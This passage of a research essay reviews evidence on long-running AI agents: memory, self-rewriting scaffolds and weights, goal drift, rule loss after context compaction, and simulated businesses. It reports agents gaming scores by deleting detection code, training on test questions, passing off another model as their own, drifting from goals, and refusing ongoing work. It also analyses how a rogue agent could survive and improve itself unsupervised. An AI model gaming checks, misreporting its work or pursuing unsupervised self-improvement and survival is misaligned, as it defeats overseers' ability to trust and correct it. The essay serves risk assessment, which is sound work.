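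A lesson that helps an agent with one kind of task can hurt its performance on another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent through 12 rounds of software repairs that drew repeatedly on the same families of task. The agent kept a new lesson only if it passed tests. Across 27 runs with Qwen3-Coder-Next and tasks in random order, keeping a separate memory for each family raised average performance by 0.055 compared with never updating the memory. A single shared memory did slightly worse than no updates. With the shared memory, the agent took lessons that had passed tests for one family and used them on others.

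### More notes, worse searches

As an agent stores more notes, the right one can become harder to find. Suppose an agent writes 20 notes a day and consults the ten that best match each new task. One note contains what the task requires, but every other note has a 1% chance of looking like a better match. After 25 days, when there are about 500 other notes, the right one is among the top ten 97% of the time. After 50 days that falls to 46%, and after 100 days to 0.5%.

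These numbers are invented, and an agent could avoid the problem by deleting old notes or searching more carefully. But the experiments do show that irrelevant material makes stored experience less useful. In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that giving agents their past experience had limited benefits because much of it was irrelevant and it took up room in the context window. Cheng and colleagues kept the stored lessons the same and changed only which ones the agent could retrieve. Limiting the search to the right family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816.

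An agent can also fail to use a note it has. In the medical task, each study measured only some of the factors that affected survival, so the agent had to combine findings from several studies. By the fifteenth study, one agent had relevant evidence from earlier studies in its notepad, but it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply to the new data and gave them all the same estimate. It scored almost the same as someone who ignored the groups altogether.

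Compaction, which shortens an agent's history so that it fits the context window, can remove details permanently. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary may omit the exact name, date or reference that the agent needs for a later action, and still score well on tests of general recall. If an agent compacts its history once a day and each compaction has a 98% chance of preserving a particular detail, the detail has a 16% chance of surviving 90 days. The agent could protect the detail by copying it into a separate file, but only if it recognised that the detail would matter.

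### Carrying experience forward or starting again

An agent could avoid bad notes by erasing its memory, but it would lose the good notes too. Suppose there are 20 ways to try to get past an obstacle and only one can work. Even that one fails 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as a temporary outage.

An agent without notes chooses at random on each attempt, so it succeeds 4% of the time. An agent with permanent notes never repeats an approach that has failed. It works through the possible approaches faster, but it rules out the right one for good if that approach fails once. A third agent erases its notes after every 20 attempts.

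| Attempts | Success without notes | Success with permanent notes | Success with notes erased after every 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 56% | 80% | 80% |
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 100 | 98% | 80% | practically 100% |

Over 20 attempts, the notes look like a clear advantage. After 40, the agent without notes has caught up with the agent with permanent notes, and it does better from then on. The agent that occasionally discards its conclusions does at least as well as either of the others throughout, but in a test that stopped after 20 attempts, it would be indistinguishable from the agent with permanent notes.

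Instead of keeping everything or erasing everything, real agents could recheck old notes, delete those that are no longer accurate, or record where each came from so that they can trace the consequences of an error. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that research had concentrated more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on correcting or discarding it. Agents may therefore be better at collecting experience than at maintaining it, though more research could change that.

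Erasing notes also can't undo what an agent has already done. If an agent has paid a bill twice because of a mistaken note, erasing its notes won't return the money. It might also remove the only record that the bill was paid and lead the agent to pay again.

### Hours of evidence about months of running

Most of the controlled comparisons use short sequences. Cheng and colleagues ran 12 rounds, and the longest sequence in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark was 120 hands of poker. *Continual Learning Exam* is much larger, with 120 professional tasks that agents work through in a fixed order. Each task has up to five assignments that build on one another. The agents can keep notes and skills throughout, but their weights stay the same.

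The longest run, by Gemini 3.7 Flash in a scaffold called Hermes-Agent, took about 102 hours of running time, or about a seventh of a 30-day month. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 42% of the assignments with one submission each. When it could get feedback on a failed submission and try again, it completed 48%. Across all 17 combinations of model and scaffold, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

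That improvement measures the value of feedback and a second attempt, not of memory. To measure the effect of memory, the researchers would have had to rerun the same agents with an empty memory at the start of each task, as they acknowledge in their paper. Later assignments also have more requirements, so a falling pass rate within a task doesn't show that memory hurt performance.

The scaffold did make a large difference. When they could revise their work, six models completed an average of 28% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw, another scaffold. Better memory might explain some of that gap, but the scaffolds also differ in other ways. An evaluator who tested a model in only one scaffold could easily misjudge how it would perform in the other.

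Even tests of memory usually reset part of the agent's state. In *Continual Learning Exam*, files and application records carry over between the assignments in a task, but each task starts with new ones. Asawa and colleagues supplied a fresh copy of the software for every repair and reset the players' chips after every hand of poker. An agent could carry a false belief into the next problem, but not damaged software or lost chips, so these tests leave out one way mistakes accumulate.

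The resets may also hide benefits. Sales forecasting, which showed by far the largest gain from memory, also let agents keep their working files, including programs and trained forecasting models. The task was also unusually favourable to memory because each new problem supplied only the previous year's sales for one shop, so an agent without memory had no access to the earlier data.

### What a test with an empty memory misses

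An evaluation that starts every run with an empty memory can misjudge how well an agent will perform once it has experience. On the database task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code scored an average of 0.21 per question when it started afresh and 0.55 when it could remember earlier questions. An evaluator who saw only the lower score would have greatly underestimated how well the agent could do after some practice. This kind of evaluation can also overestimate later performance, as it did for the poker agent whose notes cut its winnings by almost two thirds.

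Over short periods, empty-memory tests probably underestimate an agent more often than they overestimate it. All 12 systems that Asawa and colleagues tested gained from stored experience on average, although they deliberately chose tasks in which earlier problems held clues to later ones. A rogue agent would probably benefit most on routine work with clear results, such as restarting a program or renewing a rented server. An empty-memory test would tend to make it look slower and less reliable at these jobs than it would be after a month.

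For unfamiliar faults, the first-day result may be closer to the agent's later performance, because past experience helps less. Where conditions change without causing an obvious error, the test could overstate how well the agent would do later, since an empty memory contains no outdated notes. None of these studies ran long enough to show which effect would be larger after several months.

A rogue agent might not have to start with an empty memory. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* how agents turn records of past work into general facts and skills, and can now share those skills as portable packages. An agent could start with procedures that other agents had tested, and each new copy could start with everything the previous copy had learned.

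## Can an agent usefully rewrite its own software or weights?

Keeping notes doesn't change an agent's scaffold or model, but the agent could also rewrite its scaffold or, if it holds its own weights, train the model further. Researchers usually treat these two kinds of change separately, as *Harness-S* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work.

An agent that rewrites its own software or weights needs a sensible proposal, a trustworthy score for judging whether the change worked, enough computing power, and a way to undo the change if it does harm.

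| | Changing the scaffold | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Edited instructions or code | Training data and a training method |
| Score | Results on test tasks | Results on test tasks, including abilities the training wasn't meant to affect |
| Computing power | Mostly for running the tests | For the training as well as the tests |
| Way back | A copy of the old code and a working program to restore it | A copy of the old weights and a working program to load them |

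In most experiments, researchers have supplied everything except the proposal.

### A coding agent that edits itself

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any real change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and could view or overwrite whole files. The weights of its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed. Each round had five steps:

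1. A selection program chose an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the agent had failed and proposed one improvement.
3. The agent made the change to its own code.
4. A scoring program tried the new version on 10 coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it went on to 50 more, and the most promising versions to a further 140.
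5. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

The selection program favoured agents with high scores and few descendants. For an agent with score a and n working children, the chance of selection was proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that scored 50% and had four working children was only about twice as likely to be chosen as one that scored 20% and had none. The system could therefore return to a mediocre version and develop it further. Performance fell twice in the line of versions that led to the best agent.

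After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller.

The changes were ordinary engineering. The agent learned to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, to try several solutions, and to have a model choose between them. On SWE-bench, it ended up scoring about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people. A rogue agent that started with a good scaffold would probably have less to gain.

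The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. At that pace, a six-hour test would have covered one or two edits.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When the original agent did all the editing, the best score on SWE-bench was 39%, so 19 of the 30 percentage points gained by the full system didn't depend on agents becoming better editors. When the system kept only the latest working version, the best score was 23%. The researchers report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so luck may explain some of the gap between 39% and 50%.

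Only 51.3% of the new versions could still edit code. This did no harm because the system could discard a broken version and choose another from its archive. At the same failure rate, an agent that replaced itself with each new version and couldn't go back would have about a 4% chance of still being able to edit code after five changes. If it could restore the old version after 99% of failures, it would have a 68% chance of still being able to edit code after 80 changes. Newer models should break their own code less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but a backup would still let them recover from many failures that would otherwise be permanent.

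### When a better score isn't a better agent

The same researchers tried the system on a different problem. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. To detect this, the scaffold added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool, and a scoring program checked whether the model's own text imitated those markers.

One version got a perfect score after only two edits. It did this by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and the underlying fault remained. Another version scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the code was visible.

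Chance can also make a useless edit look good. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks, makes 80 edits that have no effect, and tests each version on 60 tasks. On average, the best of the 80 will score about 33%. Chance of this size can't explain the rise to 50% on SWE-bench, but it could explain all of a smaller gain. *RRSI* (2026) gives the same warning about reusing a limited set of test tasks. Its scaffolds did better on new tasks and cost less to run when the researchers constrained how the system proposed and selected edits.

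A new scaffold may also score higher because it uses more computing power. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates this effect from overfitting, where changes help only on the test tasks. Together, the two effects explained a large share of the gain in many settings. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study that gave each method equal feedback and computing power and found that automatic rewriting didn't consistently beat using more computing power on each task.

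*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) adds a useful comparison, in which an agent revises its scaffold for one task at a time instead of trying to produce a reusable design. If this works as well as a reusable design, the gains come from extra work on each task rather than a lasting improvement. A rogue agent might benefit either way, but without a lasting improvement it would have to repeat the extra work for each new task.

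### Changing how changes happen

The Darwin Gödel Machine could edit its own code, but not the step that decided what to improve, which its designers had written for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the agent edit that step too. The new system improved about as much at coding as the old one did, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

It did much better outside coding. In 100 rounds, its score for predicting whether conferences accepted research papers rose from 0 to 0.71. Its score for designing the rewards used to train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of 0 on both tasks.

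The gain in paper review is smaller than it looks. The first agent scored 0 because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. If accepted and rejected papers were equally common, guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. When the researchers adapted the old system to each task by hand, it scored 0.59 and 0.35, which wasn't significantly different from the new system's scores.

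The more interesting result is that the agents got better at making improvements. Some gave themselves a lasting memory and a record of which versions had worked. The researchers then used editing procedures that had developed on paper review and robotics to build agents that grade mathematics. Over 50 rounds, these procedures produced much better agents, while the original procedure produced almost no improvement. Even so, the researchers say they haven't established self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the agents couldn't edit the scoring or the selection of parent agents.

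If the weights stay fixed, there is probably a limit to how much an agent can gain by rewriting its scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes there is a best result any scaffold can get from a given model, so the gains must eventually run out. Before then, one improvement can make others possible. For example, a script that separates real failures from random ones lets the agent check repairs it couldn't check before. Nobody knows how close today's scaffolds are to the limit. An agent with a poor scaffold could be far from it. On the test described next, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% with an open-source one.

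### Training another model in ten hours

An agent would have to change its weights to get past a limit they set. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small open model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, a benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. It had to find its own data and write its own training code. The study used four models and seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science, coding and creative writing.

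The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions their developers had trained for general use scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, because the untrained models scored 18.1% when the researchers showed them a few worked examples.

The agents did best at function calling, where a model must write a correctly formatted request to a program. One agent raised Gemma-3-4B's score to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, Google was training a general assistant, while the agent had only one benchmark to improve. Results also varied greatly between runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 76% on function calling across its three runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

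More time didn't always help. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, although GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for up to ten. The researchers tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because agents often stopped before the tenth hour. The agents could recover from some setbacks. In one run, Opus 4.5 lost nearly six hours to a training job that was too large to finish, then used less data and raised a model's coding score from 0 to 37%.

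Newer agents have done better. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the official version scored 44.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier averages, which covered all four models. The agent's version beat the official one on function calling (93.5% to 84%) but did much worse on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%). Agents may soon improve further, because researchers have begun to train them for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate practice tasks for this training.

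Some agents cheated. An AI judge that audited the newer agents in the original study flagged 23 cases, most of which involved training on the test questions or close copies of them. Twelve of these came from 84 runs of Opus 4.6, the best performer. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's score. A rogue agent that made the same mistake would have nobody to correct it, and might replace itself with a version that had only memorised the test.

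After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's official model as its own. That broke the rules of the test, but outside a test it might be the sensible choice. An agent doesn't have to invent an improvement if it can adopt a better published model or scaffold, though the resulting agent might not have the same aims.

All these agents trained models much smaller than the ones they ran on. As a rule of thumb, ordinary training of all the weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with 2 bytes for running the model at its usual precision. Training a model with 4 billion weights therefore takes about 64 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 200 H100s. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume for one H100, ten hours would cost $5,000 to $6,000. Training only a small set of added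 weights would take perhaps 25 H100s and cost $625 to $750. These costs are for one attempt and exclude testing, and most attempts might not help.

### From one task to a whole research programme

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up on one task involving training code. But in its September 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, the company says it found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research due to AI.

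Both can be true, because research consists of many kinds of work. If a share f of the work goes 52 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f + f/52)

If 10% of the work went 52 times as fast, the whole would go only 11% faster. Even if half of the work did, the whole would go slightly less than twice as fast. The remaining work might include choosing what to study, waiting for large training runs and deciding whether a result is real.

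The finding about Opus 5.5 is a reason not to infer rapid general self-improvement from a large gain on one scored task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the field, similarly attributes a large share of the gains from self-changing agents to better engineering rather than to improvements that lead to further improvements. The Opus 5.5 finding is still consistent with AI having sped up Anthropic's research by a sustained factor of 1.5, which would matter a great deal over several years.

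A rogue agent would have much less computing power than Anthropic and no human researchers, which would make it harder to improve its own software or weights. But it wouldn't need to advance the state of the art. Making its own server cheaper to run could help it survive, even if the same improvement would be trivial for a laboratory.

### Without a benchmark or a laboratory

One view is that an agent on its own would lose most of these gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a set of tasks with known solutions, but no benchmark measures whether an agent will survive for months. The model that proposed improvements could also see the private tests. The system's designers wrote the selection program, kept it out of the agents' reach, and read the agents' changes to check that they hadn't memorised the tests.

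A long robotics experiment supports this view. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), an agent added skills to a robot's library over 123 rounds, while people made 113 repairs to the surrounding program. That was about twice the number of library changes the agent had accepted. Most of the repairs corrected what the agent was told, remembered or was rewarded for. Without them, the agent exploited errors in the scoring, stopped making progress when its inputs stopped changing, and drew wrong lessons from its own history. But the agent was often the first to identify a fault in the program, so it might have needed less help if it had been allowed to make those repairs itself.

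The opposing view is that an agent can score itself by the results of its actions in the world. A rogue agent could see how much it earned, how long its programs stayed up and which of its actions failed. It could also save past failures and use them to test each new version. *GUARD* (2026) describes a system that works without an outside grader. The model checks its own work against simple requirements, and the system keeps a change only if the gains outweigh anything the change broke. It also records rejected changes so that it doesn't repeat them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it solves software problems.

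How useful these signals are depends on how often they arrive and how noisy they are. If a program crashes ten times a day and an edit cuts that to two, the agent can tell within a day. Income is much harder to interpret. Suppose an agent earns an average of $100 a day, with a daily standard deviation of $100. For a change to be reliably detectable, the difference in average income should be at least twice its standard error. If an edit raises income by 50%, detecting the change takes about 32 days of data before the edit and 32 after. If the edit raises income by 5%, it takes almost nine years of data on each side.

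These figures apply only if nothing else affects income in the meantime. But customers and competitors change too, so the agent could easily credit an edit with a rise in income that would have happened anyway. It could reduce this problem by running the old and new versions side by side, at roughly twice the cost.

Survival is an especially poor signal, because a single agent can't learn from its own terminal failure. Copies could learn from each other's failures, but slowly. Suppose an agent keeps ten copies of each version running and replaces any that fail. If the old version lasts 30 days on average and the new one lasts 60, the agent should expect about ten failures among the old copies in a month and five among the new. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

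On this evidence, a lone agent could probably improve the parts of its scaffold that fail often and visibly, provided it kept a working backup. It would have much more trouble telling whether a change had slightly raised its income or lowered the risk of a rare disaster. Retraining its own weights looks harder still, because it would have to pay for the training and then check for damage to abilities it might not use for weeks.

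## Does a long-running agent keep the aims and limits it was tested with?

Evaluators test a model with particular weights, in a particular scaffold, with particular instructions and usually an empty memory. After three months, the agent's memory is full of its own notes, and it may have replaced much of its scaffold or even its weights. The original test results are then for a different system from the one that is running.

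The changes can affect the agent's conduct as well as its abilities. A conduct test checks whether an agent pursues its assigned goal and follows its rules, even when circumstances push it to do otherwise. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *Artificial Id* that once an agent carries its state from task to task, good conduct has to be a property of the continuing system, and no single run can establish it.

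### A goal under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's context, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represented one trading quarter, in which the agent could buy and sell stocks. The agent also received news of more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy investors, but no instruction to change its goal.

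Some stocks suited the agent's goal and others suited the competing one, so the researchers could score the agent by what it bought:

drift = share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − share with pressure

An agent that spent 80% of its budget on the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2 for drift. If it spent a larger share on the right stocks under pressure, it would score zero.

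When the prompt simply stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.25 and 0.37 after 30 steps if the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. They drifted much less when the prompt emphasized that this was their only goal.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then notice when to return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, although in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the old ones.

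The content of the record seemed to matter more than its length. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the investors' messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. This suggests that models partly copy their own earlier behaviour, as they did in the running-total experiment.

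*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 steps of pressure. But several did when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some models identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered well, so the effect depends on the setting.

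A long-running agent could inherit drift in this way if it switched to a newer model and kept its old records. Testing the new model with an empty memory wouldn't reveal the problem.

Some newer agents also drift without being given a bad record from another model. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave three coding agents a rule and a series of 12 tasks, and ran each experiment ten times. In one experiment, the rule put speed ahead of a security check, but the code contained comments in favor of the check. An AI judge found that GPT-5 mini never deliberately broke the rule on the first task but always did by the ninth, so a one-task test would have missed the drift. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed the rule.

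### Rules that a summary leaves out

An agent can also break a rule because its scaffold has removed the rule from its context. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long series of harmless tasks. The scaffold then compacted the history into a summary, and the agent received a request that the rule forbade. A program checked whether the agent's next action broke the rule. The experiment covered seven models and nine rules, with three runs of each combination.

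No model broke a rule that was still in its full context. After the context was compacted into a summary once, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. For five of the models, Chen also checked whether each summary had kept the rule. These agents broke 38% of the rules that the summary had left out and none that it had kept.

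The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. In a smaller comparison, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Test results for GLM-5.1 in one scaffold could therefore be misleading for another scaffold that uses a different model to write summaries.

Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as destroying a live database. A conduct test that covered only obvious harms would miss most of the increase.

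Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so 30% isn't a typical rate for agents in use. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28% to 7%. But the main experiment had only one compaction. In a separate test, violations reached 78% after four compactions, and an agent that ran for months would probably go through many more.

An agent that forgets a rule may work more smoothly than before, in which case it would have no reason to look for what is missing. Forgetting a fact, by contrast, may eventually cause an error that reveals the gap.

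### What self-improvement does to conduct

An agent that changes itself can become less safe without anyone intending it if the score used to choose which changes to keep doesn't include conduct. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this effect in agents that changed their memory, workflow, tools or weights.

In the memory test, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B drew lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. In the workflow test, a search program spent 20 rounds improving the procedure that an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B used for coding problems. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code. As a simple fix, they also tried telling the first agent to treat its memories only as a reference and the second to pay attention to safety.

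| Change and measure | Before | After | After with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The improved workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts at each problem and tended to pick the most detailed one, which could also be the most harmful. The memory result is harder to interpret because Shao and colleagues compared a prompt that contained the lessons with one that had none, so any long passage of coding advice may have weakened the refusals.

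In 25 cases designed to expose security faults, agents built on eight models made and reused a vulnerable tool, or used a sound one carelessly, 65.5% of the time on average.

Models with 7 or 14 billion weights gradually became less safe as they trained further on coding problems they had written themselves, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

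Memory can change an agent's behavior more suddenly. In a 100-round simulation, a customer-service agent was about as safe after 50 rounds as at the start. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 it was behaving much worse. A 50-round test would have missed this change, and in another run the damaging incident might have happened in the first week or not at all.

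All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be less prone to such changes. The results still show that a self-improving agent can become less safe through ordinary work, without any attack or harmful training data.

### Drift in a rogue agent

Drift can also make an agent less dangerous, because a rogue agent that planned to accumulate money and copies of itself would have to keep to the plan for months. Menon and colleagues argue that agents' inability to keep a goal over long runs currently limits the danger from deception and manipulation, and that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. If they are right, the newer models' steadiness under pressure helps a developer whose agent has a good goal but increases the danger if the goal is harmful.

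A rogue agent could also get stuck on part of its plan. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal, so the agent spends resources on steps that seem reasonable but achieve little. For example, an agent that meant to set up more copies of itself might spend weeks perfecting its bookkeeping instead.

An agent can keep paying its bills and restarting its programs without a grand plan, or any memory of why it wanted to keep running. If making money began as a means and became its only aim, the agent might last longer than one that kept spending its income on something else. Drift in a rogue agent's aims is therefore more reason to doubt that it would carry out an elaborate scheme than to expect it to stop running.

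Saebo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more likely to abandon a rule that conflicted with security or privacy than one that protected them. An agent set up for a harmful purpose might similarly drift back towards the values from its training. That would be a weak safeguard, because Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under pressure, and the agents in Shao and colleagues' study became more willing to write harmful code.

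Forgetting rules could hurt a rogue agent directly. For example, it could run out of money if a summary left out a rule to keep enough for next month's server bill. Self-training could also make it less careful. After one computer-use agent retrained itself, it no longer avoided phishing sites as it had before.

### Restating the goal from a file

One remedy is to have the scaffold load the goal and rules from a file at the start of every session. This works well against forgetting, at least in short tests. In Chen's experiments, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the scaffold left intact. Copying the rule back word for word after every compaction also kept violations at 0% for all seven models. It took only about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of the permitted requests in a separate test. However, some agents disregarded a restated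 rule when a message falsely claimed the operator's authority.

An agent with a 0% violation rate in a test may still break a rule over several months. In Chen's larger comparison, the results for agents with restated rules were compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%. At that rate, an agent that received one forbidden request a day would have a 72% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 90 days.

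Restating a rule also can't help much if the agent already has it in its context and breaks it anyway. Saebo and colleagues kept their rules in a file that the scaffold loaded into the system prompt, and GPT-5 mini still ended up breaking one every time. Menon and colleagues had agents seek profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to call for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. So for some models, a long record of earlier behaviour can outweigh a correct instruction.

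Starting a new session would remove much of that record, which might make restating more effective. But a long-running agent would still have its notes, which could carry the old behaviour forward. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in dialogues where users revised their requests. Giving models a correct statement of the final request helped, but they still did worse than when they received the task in a single message.

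Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a more hopeful picture. They measured how far small models' word predictions departed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for behaviour that fits the goal. If D is the size of that gap, they modelled its average change from one turn to the next as

change in D = a + bD

When b is negative, a large gap tends to shrink, and D settles around −a/b. The gap leveled off in the tests, and reminders of the goal lowered that level, from 20.4 to 17.6 for one model, though in some cases drift resumed after the reminder. The dialogues were short, and random noise in the measurements can make b look negative, so the results are weak evidence that drift would stay limited for months.

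None of these experiments followed an agent through weeks of separate sessions with its goals restated at each one. Chen's test of restated rules comes closest, but it covered only single sessions. Research on long unsupervised runs is scarce. In the first search for their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues found that only 10 of 1,419 papers were mainly about why long runs fail or how people can oversee them.

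The remedy also depends on who controls the file. A developer can prevent an agent from editing its own rules. A rogue agent would control its own file and could restate its plan as easily as a developer restates a rule, so forgetting alone is unlikely to stop it. But if it saved a mistaken version of the plan, every later session would start from that version.

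## What happened when agents ran for a simulated year or for real weeks?

Most of the experiments so far isolate one effect, such as repairing an error or keeping a note. An agent that runs a business faces all of these effects at once. It has to notice its mistakes, remember what its suppliers charge and keep to its goal, and any money it wastes early leaves it with less to spend later. Several research groups have tested this in simulated businesses, and a few companies have let agents run real ones.

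### A vending machine with a daily fee

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine and $500. Backlund and Petersson run Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. The agent pays a $2 daily fee. To earn money, it has to find wholesalers, order goods by email, have the machine stocked, set prices and collect the cash. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates how many customers buy, based on the price, the weather and the day of the week. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours.

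The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes and look them up. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs, and most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time.

| | Average final worth | Final worth in the worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
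| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One human player | $844 | $844 | still selling after 67 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The final worth includes unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more on average than the human player, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs, and in at least one it sold nothing. An evaluator who looked at a single run would have had a two-in-five chance of picking an unprofitable one.

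The human result comes from one person who played for five hours with no prior knowledge of the task. That person thought they were very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played. They may well have been right, but one run can't show how often people would fail.

### The delivery that hadn't arrived

Most of the breakdowns started when the agent assumed too early that a delivery had arrived. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent gave instructions to restock the machine. If the goods came later in the day, the instruction produced an error. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again in the afternoon, but it usually decided that something more serious was wrong and tried to fix that.

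In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime and refused to do any more work, although it still had $476. An agent using o3-mini also misjudged a delivery, and later began to write out the names of its tools instead of calling them. It could do nothing for the last 1,300 or so messages of the run.

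A few agents recovered after a long time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, wrote that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Eventually it found that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, tried again and made some sales.

The agents could have recovered from these errors. They got an error message, and such messages helped agents in other experiments. But this one showed only that restocking had failed, and the agents guessed the wrong reason. The more energetically an agent acted on its wrong diagnosis, the further it strayed from running the business. The models are old, though, and the agents in *ASIWorld*, the survival game described earlier, mostly got past obvious obstacles in the end.

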